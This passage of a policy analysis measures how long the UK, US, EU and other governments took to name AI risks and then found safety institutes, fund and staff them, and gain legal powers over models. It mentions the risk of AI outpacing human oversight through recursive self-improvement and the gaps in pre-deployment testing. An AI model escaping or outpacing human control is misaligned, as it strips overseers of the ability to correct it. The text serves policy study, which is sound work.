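The Force doesn't end any lag, because it has senior people but no testers and no power to compel anyone. It might shorten later lags if its members can quickly settle disputes between departments, which were supposedly the trouble at CAISSI. But it could just as easily increase the number of people who must approve a decision. Ferguson's position could complicate its work, because his commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force has to coordinate with.

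The American founding lag still ended when the institute opened in February 2024, but the institute had a permanent director for only about three of the seven months between April and early November 2026. Judging readiness by the founding lag therefore also requires checking whether the institute still does the work it was founded to do.

### The European Union

The European Commission set out its first general approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018. It wrote that some uses of AI "may raise" new ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable for damage and whether automated decisions are biased. That wording is close to Arlund's "might one day". The Commission was firmer in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020, which listed opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use as risks and proposed rules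 to address them. The white paper's date is therefore the better starting point for those harms.

The European Commission created the European AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February. Its five units began work under a new structure in June. One handles the safety of the most capable models, and others support research or encourage businesses to adopt AI, so the same office promotes the industry and oversees it. Baumgartner and Jones describe a similar arrangement in the early years of American nuclear power, although the AI Office's legal duties make a similar monopoly over policy less likely.

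The Commission created the office, its central body for AI, 48 months after the white paper named AI's risks in general. That figure is misleading in one respect, because national authorities do much of the work on discrimination and privacy, while the office's distinctive job is to supervise general-purpose models. The white paper hardly considered such models, which few people outside the field had heard of in 2020. The Commission's response to frontier models took about four months, counting from the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union signed in its own right.

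### What the starting date does to the lag

The table shows the months from each candidate document to the day each body opened, rounded to the nearest month. The United States body counts as open from the day its first director was appointed, and the European Union body from the day the founding decision took effect.

| Government and opening date | Starting document | Date | Founding lag |
|---|---|---|---|
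| Britain, 2 November 2023 | National AI Strategy | 22 September 2021 | 25 months |
| Britain | National Risk Register | 3 August 2023 | 3 months |
| Britain | Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 1 day |
| United States, 7 February 2024 | White House report on AI | 12 October 2016 | 88 months |
| United States | National Security Commission on AI | 1 March 2021 | 35 months |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 3 months |
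| European Union, 21 February 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | 25 April 2018 | 70 months |
| European Union | White paper | 19 February 2020 | 48 months |
| European Union | Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 4 months |

The American lag is about 29 times as long measured from 2016 as from 2023, and no statistical adjustment can fix a comparison that depends so much on the starting date. It is more sensible to measure each lag from the document that first named the risk in question. For loss of control, those documents are the 2021 strategy in Britain, the 2023 order in the United States and the Bletchley Declaration for the European Union, which give lags of 25 months, 3 months and 4 months respectively.

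On those figures, Britain had by far the longest lag of the three, although it was the first to open an institute and to start testing. Its lag was longer because it named the risk two years before the others did. A government could shorten its lag by not naming a risk until its institute was ready to open, so the lag should always be reported with the opening date.

In 2023, the United States announced its AI safety institute two days after Biden's executive order on AI, and Britain announced its own one day after the Bletchley Declaration. Officials had clearly prepared the acknowledgements and the institutes together for the same summit, so these lags reflect how the announcements were scheduled. The governments did the real work in the preceding months, before they had said publicly what they believed.

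### Six other governments

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which gives them a common starting point. Each had already published something about AI's risks. Those earlier documents mostly cover privacy, fairness and safety in general, and they range from a Chinese state plan to a Canadian bill, so the lags in the fourth column aren't suitable for ranking the six countries.

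| Country | Earlier national document | Institute and date | Lag from that document | Lag from Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, March 2019 | AI Safety Institute, 14 February 2024 | about 59 months | 3 months |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, January 2019 | AI Safety Institute, 22 May 2024 | about 64 months | 7 months |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (bill), June 2022 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 12 November 2024 | about 29 months | 12 months |
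| South Korea | National Strategy for AI, December 2019 | AI Safety Institute, 27 November 2024 | about 59 months | 13 months |
| India | National Strategy for AI (discussion paper), June 2018 | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced 30 January 2025 | at least 79 months | at least 15 months |
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | about 91 months | 15 months |

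India's date is when a minister made the announcement, so its lag is a minimum. China's association is a network of existing universities and research institutes that acts as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is less clearly a government testing body than the others. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Japan put its institute inside a government agency for information technology, and South Korea put its own inside a national electronics laboratory.

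None of the six built an agency from scratch, and neither did Britain or the United States. This supports Pressman and Wildavsky's argument about approvals only weakly, because there is no free-standing agency to compare them with.

Five of the six launches came within a fortnight of an international AI meeting. Singapore's came on the last day of the AI summit in Seoul. Canada's and South Korea's came within nine days of the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. India made its announcement eleven days before the Paris summit of February 2025, and China launched its association during that summit. Only about a fifth of the days between November 2023 and February 2025 were that close to one of these meetings or the Bletchley summit. Summits probably acted much like Kingdon's policy windows, giving ministers a deadline and an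 audience, though they may have sped up the announcements more than the work itself.

### A new naming in November 2026

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the director and research director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using their own models to build the next ones. AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Its subject was recursive self-improvement, which AISI's *Technical primer* defines as the complete automation of AI research, with each generation of AI building its successor without human help.

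The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. Their measurements included the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

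Burnham adopted the warning the day after the letter. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain therefore named this risk on 30 November 2026. That date counts despite the directors' uncertainty, because a government can take responsibility for a danger without being sure it will happen.

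Two other possible dates fall two months earlier. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of a race towards self-improving superintelligence, but "risks" is too vague to count as naming a specific risk. By 28 September, heads of state had also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, is a reply from the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demanding limits on self-improvement. The joint statement's general call for control of frontier models largely repeats what governments had signed at Bletchley. Even if either date were right, the start of the lag would move by less than three months.

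It is hard to tell why Burnham acted within a day. The letter came from officials he had reason to trust, and it arrived days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled. Theories about trusted advisers and theories about visible harm both predict a quick response in that situation. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he also called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, so he was already paying attention when the attack and the letter came.

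There is a good case against measuring the lag from a new date. De Zoete and Burnikell feared that people would lose control of AI, a risk Britain had named in 2021 and again at Bletchley. If every new warning reset the count, a government could keep its measured lags short just by issuing more warnings. In April 2026, for example, two ministers told businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once needed rare expertise. The letter updated a risk that Britain had already named, since the Bletchley Declaration had listed cyberattacks among the dangers of AI and AISI had been testing for them for more than two years.

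Self-improvement differs because monitoring it requires information that AISI's founders didn't plan to collect. Pre-deployment testing examines a finished model shortly before its public release. A company could automate most of its research with models that it never releases, and testers who wait for a release would find out late. AISI's primer warns that faster progress could outpace the measuring of abilities and the development of safeguards. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their leading models, which is the information needed to monitor this risk. Twelve days before Burnham spoke, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training and on companies' internal use of models among the gaps in British regulation.

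A fair rule is to measure a new lag only for capacity that the earlier naming did not already call for. Britain's founding lag then stays the same. Measuring it from the later naming would give minus 37 months, because the institute was already open, and would not show how quickly ministers responded.

Capacity can lead a government to name a risk, as well as result from naming one. Burnham named this risk because an institute inside his government had staff who could measure the trend and explain it to him. A country without such an institute might have taken longer to name the risk, and its lag would not have started until it did. A drawback of relying on an institute is that it has some interest in finding dangers that justify more work for itself, and Burnham's response gave AISI a larger role abroad. But AI companies have also said publicly that their models now do a growing share of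 their research, so the warning doesn't rest on AISI's word alone.

Britain's lag in gaining legal powers over loss of control as a whole should still be counted from September 2021, and it had passed 62 months when Burnham spoke. A second count, for self-improvement, covers only officials' ability to see inside companies' research. It began on 30 November 2026 and will end when British officials first check for themselves how much of a new model was built by its predecessor.

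## Budgets and staff

When Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, the science department employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, he wrote in the taskforce's first progress report that September. By then, ministers had already announced £100 million for the taskforce, and 21 months had passed since they named the risk of losing control of AI.

Budget figures are easy to misread because governments and reporters quote them from different stages of the process. Money that a minister or president *announces* may be new or may repeat an earlier promise, and it may cover one year or ten. In the United States, Congress can *authorise* spending by passing a law that describes a programme and often caps its funding but provides no money. Congress *appropriates* money in a yearly spending law, which lets the agency hire people and sign contracts. The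 agency has *spent* the money only when it pays the salaries and bills, and it may spend less than Congress appropriated. Britain mostly skips the authorising stage. The Treasury gives each department a spending limit, the Commons votes on the money each year, and the department's accounts later show what it spent.

### Britain

Hogarth's team at the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams.

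The earlier £100 million was start-up money and the later figure is a yearly budget, so the lower number is not a cut. When it launched the institute, the government promised to keep funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

The £100 million is the only early target for measuring Britain's funding lag. If the £66 million a year began in April 2024 and the taskforce had spent nothing before then, total funding passed £100 million around October 2025, 48 months after Britain named loss of control as a risk. The real lag is probably shorter, because the taskforce was already paying researchers in 2023.

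AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers share that programme, so adding its value to AISI's budget would greatly exaggerate the institute's resources. AISI gives outside researchers grants worth more than £15 million in total. If those come out of its yearly budget, it has less left for its own testing.

On 23 October 2026, five days before the budget, the government said it would invest another £120 million in AISI and £100 million in a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, so its funding will add little to Britain's ability to examine AI models.

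The newspaper's account of the announcement doesn't give the number of years either sum covers, so the increase is hard to judge. If AISI received all £120 million in one year, its budget would nearly triple, to £186 million. Spread over three years, the extra money would raise its annual budget to £106 million. Spread over five, it would raise it to £90 million, an increase of about a third.

By adding the money, ministers implied that £66 million a year was no longer enough. It would be unfair to count this as a failure to meet the 2023 target, because a government that kept raising its ambitions would always seem to be behind. It makes more sense to measure the original lag against that target and record the increase separately.

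The institute received a large sum in 2023, then a level budget, then another large sum. This pattern fits Baumgartner and Jones's expectation that budgets change in jumps, although one institute is slim evidence. The second jump followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so visible harm may explain that jump better than it explains the institute's founding.

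### Hiring outside the usual rules

Few people can test frontier models, and AI companies pay them far more than civil servants earn. Ordinary British civil service recruitment is also slow. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, which usually means an advert, a shortlist and interviews against set criteria. The Civil Service Commission, the independent body that enforces this rule, can allow exceptions where the civil service needs them. One exception lets departments hire specialists on temporary appointments of up to two years without a full competition.

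In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite offering less than the private sector. They cite as evidence the Commission's January 2026 account of its support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

AISI also pays more than the usual civil service scales allow. Adverts for its most senior technical posts have offered £145,000, about twice what a civil servant of similar rank would earn elsewhere in the department. More than half of the £145,000 is a special allowance for technical talent, added to an ordinary salary.

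These arrangements probably explain much of AISI's speed, but they have drawbacks. Temporary appointments run out, so departments that rely on them must keep recruiting or seek approval for extensions. Open competition protects against favouritism, and each exception weakens that protection a little. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests, which adds to the risk of capture.

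The American centre faces greater obstacles to hiring from the industry. The White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to its dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. The removal may have discouraged Anthropic researchers who were thinking of joining the government.

### The United States

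Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. A stopgap law extended funding through fiscal year 2025, and Congress again allowed up to $10 million for 2026. Over those three years, the institute changed its name and took on new duties, while inflation reduced what $10 million could buy.

Some reports give $55 million for 2026 instead. Both figures come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, in which the appropriations committees set out how agencies should divide their money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement at NIST, the centre's parent agency, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through the centre.

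The $55 million is therefore a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and the $10 million is a maximum for the centre. NIST could comply with both and still give the centre less than $10 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations described the same split in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) and asked Congress to increase both sums.

Although an explanatory statement isn't part of a law's text, this law gives its statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one that accompanies a formal compromise between the House and Senate, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Congress also directed agencies to follow the statement and to seek approval before cutting any programme it lists, according to Federal Budget IQ.

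The money also came late. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). An agency can't easily hire until it knows its budget.

For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $854 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847 million it received for 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) is more generous to the centre itself, recommending up to $15 million. Some of this would go to grants for hardware security and location checks on AI chips, so money for testing models would rise by less than $5 million. The committee also wants NIST to write a security framework for AI systems in federal agencies within 180 days, which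 would add to the workload.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for the centre. The two chambers still have to agree. The stopgap law funding the government in the meantime expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

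Authorisation happens separately, in a different committee. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) recounts. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

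Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, then $20 million. If they are right, the committee approved the largest amount it could, though its chairman and the bill's sponsor both wanted more.

As a result, there are four different figures for the same centre in the same year:

| Figure for 2027 | Stage | Position in early December 2026 |
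|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Proposed authorisation | Obernolte withdrew the amendment |
| $20 million | Authorisation in a House bill | Congress has not passed the bill |
| Up to $15 million | Recommended appropriation | The House and Senate have not agreed |
| About $10 million a year | Stopgap funding, which normally continues last year's rate | In force until 11 December |

The centre can currently use only the amount in the last row, which is a tenth of the amount in the first.

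The small budget is more likely due to Congress's several stages of approval, and to an administration that wants to shrink the centre's parent agency, than to hostility from industry. By August, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News, which fits the idea that companies tolerate a voluntary testing institute more readily than a regulator.

The length of the American funding lag depends on whose target is used. In its budget request for 2025, the Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute. Measured against that request, the lag has lasted 37 months so far, counting from the executive order of October 2023. The Trump administration has set no comparable target for the centre, and Obernolte doubted that anyone could name the right one.

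### Six to one, or eight to one

Comparisons of the British and American institutes' funding disagree. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American one. An Associated Press story on ABC News put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

Hürriyet Daily News converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, which implies about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. The answer then depends on what one counts on the American side:

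| American figure for 2026 | What it includes | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's appropriation | 8.9 |
| $15 million | The appropriation and half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| $55 million | All of NIST's AI research | 1.6 |

Transformer used the middle figure. The $10 million loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation. The exact multiple is closer to nine than to eight, which a weaker pound or rounding would explain.

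The six-to-one ratio is a better guide to what the two bodies could spend in 2026, while nine to one better reflects the funding they can count on. A loan ends after two years, and the borrower normally has to repay it. The $55 million doesn't belong in this comparison because most of it pays for NIST's other AI research.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many people as the American centre. If that holds for technical staff, the American centre had around 30 technical staff, and AISI had nearly twice as much money per person. AISI probably spends some of the extra money on outside grants and computing. Salaries don't explain the difference, because American engineers generally cost more.

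The gap between the British and American budgets could grow. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years and Congress adopts the House's $15 million, the British budget will be about 9.5 times the American one. If Congress passes nothing new and the loan runs out, it will be about 14 times as large.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission planned more than 140 staff for the AI Office when it set out the office's structure in May 2024. In 2025 it counted more than 125, so about 15 of the planned posts were vacant.

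By the Commission's count, the office is about as large as AISI's technical team. But that count includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists, and it doesn't show how many people can test a model. If the 140 posts were spread evenly over the office's five units, the AI safety unit would have 28 people, so that unit may be nearer in size to the American centre than to AISI.

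Much of the office also came from an existing Commission directorate whose staff already worked on AI policy. This gave the office experienced officials from the start, but it added fewer people to the Commission than the office's total headcount. The Commission has tried to make up for its lack of testers by paying for outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work over three years, on risks that included biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is about €3 million a year, which is small next to AISI's budget.

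### What auditors found

Auditors have mostly examined whether governments can find staff to use AI, rather than staff to test it. Their findings are still relevant because both kinds of team recruit from much the same small group of people.

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and 70% named skills as a barrier to adopting AI. A year later the Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. Special pay and recruitment did much to help AISI grow over the same period, but AISI is an exception, and British regulators have to hire under the ordinary rules.

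Regulators also have much less money to build up their AI expertise. In February 2024 the government offered them a total of £10 million, which the Commons science committee called "clearly insufficient" in its report on AI governance that May. Britain's capacity against algorithmic discrimination, which those regulators handle, has therefore grown far more slowly than one would expect from the figure of £66 million a year.

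The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that the Defense Department had neither defined nor identified its AI workforce. Without knowing which of its employees work on AI, a department can't determine how many more it needs. This is a reason to be wary of government-wide headcounts and to prefer figures from a single institute with a narrow mandate.

### What money and headcounts leave out

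An institute's budget may not reflect how well it tests models. According to Transformer, the American centre's technical talent is widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Yet the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's 2026 decisions about whether OpenAI and Anthropic could release particular models. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and seems to have more influence within its own government.

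Results are a better guide to an institute's capacity than budgets, but harder to compare. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that the American centre had. AISI's extra money may not explain the difference, because companies choose what goes into those reports and the American centre may have told them about flaws privately. Each institute's results also depend on how long it had the model and what the company let it do.

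More useful figures would be the share of frontier models each institute tests before release and how often developers fix the problems it finds. AISI publishes some of its results, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. According to Transformer, the American centre halted publication in June 2026, so its results can't be checked in the same way.

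Funding also doesn't guarantee that an institute will have models to test. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its budget and staff didn't change during that time, so the interruption wouldn't appear in figures for either.

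## When legal powers arrived

AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in 2026 because no British law obliges companies to share them. Money and staff can't make up for a missing power of this sort. Legal powers over AI models come in four kinds:

- The power to demand information lets officials require documents such as safety tests, training records or accident reports.
- The power to test lets officials run their own experiments on a model, with access on terms they set.
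- The power to fine gives companies a reason to obey.
- The power to stop a release lets officials keep a model off the market or withdraw one already on sale.

The legal-powers lag ends when officials can use at least one legal power against the risk, so a government can have a short lag and still lack the power it needs most.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission gained all four powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It had published its white paper on AI's risks 77 months earlier, in February 2020. That October the leaders of the member states asked it for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and on 21 April 2021 it proposed a law. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the later steps. The member states agreed their position in December 2022, and they reached a deal with the European Parliament on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The AI Act came into force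 on 1 August 2024.

The lag from proposal to enforceable power was 63 months. Negotiation took almost 32 of them, and formal approval and publication took almost 8. The remaining 24 were a phase-in period set by the law. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine a model maker for ignoring those duties until August 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explains that the AI Office could deal with companies only informally during that last year. It worked with them on a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed.

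The 63 months measure the response to frontier models poorly, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. It sorted AI systems by their use, into unacceptable, high and limited risk, but a model that can write poems or code has no single use. The member states and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes. ChatGPT came out six days before the member states settled their position, and the Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. That November, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

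The legal powers arrived 33 months after the Bletchley Declaration, in which the EU named loss of control. The EU founded the AI Office 4 months after the declaration. Adding the powers late to the AI Act saved about two and a half years. If the Commission had proposed a separate law on the day of the declaration, and it had moved at the same pace as the AI Act, the powers would have arrived in February 2029. Attaching a proposal to a bill already under negotiation is one of the tactics Zeckhauser described.

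### What the Commission can now do

The Commission can require any maker of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documents and summaries of its training data. If those are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted 13 days before the powers began, lets it require access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. AISI, which relies on goodwill, has no comparable right.

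Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Alphabet's size, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep one off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds a likely breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Companies don't have to submit their models for testing before release, so this power depends on officials learning about a danger in time.

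The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the office had sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Those requests followed security incidents that summer, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*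 (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The Commission appears to have used only the first of its powers so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a campaign newsletter, reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

Fines will probably take much longer than letters. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That law's duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. The Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine for a general-purpose model would come in about November 2028. Christoph also points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience with competition cases, while the AI Office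 has few staff for its task.

### The postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps select job applicants, are the oldest part of the Act and will apply last. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

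Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products such as lifts and toys have until 2 August 2028. The EU took 8 months to postpone this part of the AI Act, compared with 39 months to bring the Act into force. If the 2027 date holds, the lag for stand-alone systems will be 93 months from the white paper, which named discrimination as a risk of AI.

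The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies responsible for supervising the rules and checking products. Companies would have had to comply with legal requirements before anyone had written down in detail what compliance meant. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on how companies manage quality, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

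In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the delay a missed opportunity. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing them.

The case for waiting is stronger if governments that legislated early had to postpone their rules. The EU had to postpone its early rules for high-risk systems, while its rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators wrote 31 months into the process, started on time. But early drafting may not explain the difference. General-purpose models have no official standards either, and the Commission hasn't asked for any. Companies could follow the voluntary code of practice instead, and the Commission could enforce the rules itself without waiting for 27 national authorities.

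The same law that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and it applied from 2 December, less than seven months later. A short list of forbidden practices needs no technical standards, so it can take effect much sooner than engineering requirements.

### California and New York

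California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state's attorney general to sue before a disaster happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of academics to study the question, and they reported in June 2025.

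Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legal-powers lag was 15 months if his veto message counts as naming the risk, or 23 months if measured from the introduction of SB 1047. This is a rare case of a government that waited, learned something and then legislated, as those who argue for waiting recommend.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, risks that testers who examine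 only finished products would miss. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore demand some information and seek small fines, but it can't test a model or stop a release.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the power to stop a release was the most contested part and was removed, which fits Bazerman and Watkins's expectation that governments leave the costliest powers until last.

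State powers may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, and several proposals in Congress would override some of them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 AI bills into one, the AI Basic Act, and passed it in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, 27 months after the Bletchley Declaration. The science ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's offices and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Because the fines are so small for a large AI company, the ministry's power to issue orders matters more.

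China gained the power to stop a release much earlier. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final rules took effect on 15 August. Before launching a public chatbot that could influence public opinion, companies must register it and pass a security assessment. Officials can demand an account of its training data and algorithms, and can order it offline.

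The regulator could move this quickly because it wrote the rules with six other agencies and needed no vote in a legislature. Pressman and Wildavsky would expect a process that needs so few approvals to be fast. The regulator also already ran a system for registering recommendation algorithms, which it could extend.

China's speed is a poor model for other governments' work on loss of control, because the assessments focus on politically forbidden and otherwise illegal content. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover an AI system that a Chinese company used only for its own research, however capable it was.

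### Britain's promised law

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to introduce suitable legislation. It later considered a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, but published neither bill. By December 2026, more than 28 months after the speech, Britain had still not closed the lag between naming loss of control as a risk and gaining legal powers to address it.

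Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI still can't compel companies to share models and that only legislation would change this. The cabinet committee and international agreement that Andy Burnham announced on 30 November wouldn't give AISI that power by themselves.

There is a reasonable case for Britain's approach. AISI had been testing unreleased models for almost three years by the time the EU could compel access. Nearly all the companies involved are American, and they might delay releasing models in Britain or share less with its testers if a new law made them treat AISI as an opponent. Companies are also likely to give a regulator the documents a law specifies, but they may tell a trusted partner about problems that no law anticipated.

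The 17-day interruption weakens this case. The companies withheld models because the White House asked them to, not because they were unhappy with AISI. A British law might not have prevented that, since the companies would probably still have obeyed their own government, but it would at least have given them a legal reason to object.

### Washington's lost power and pending bills

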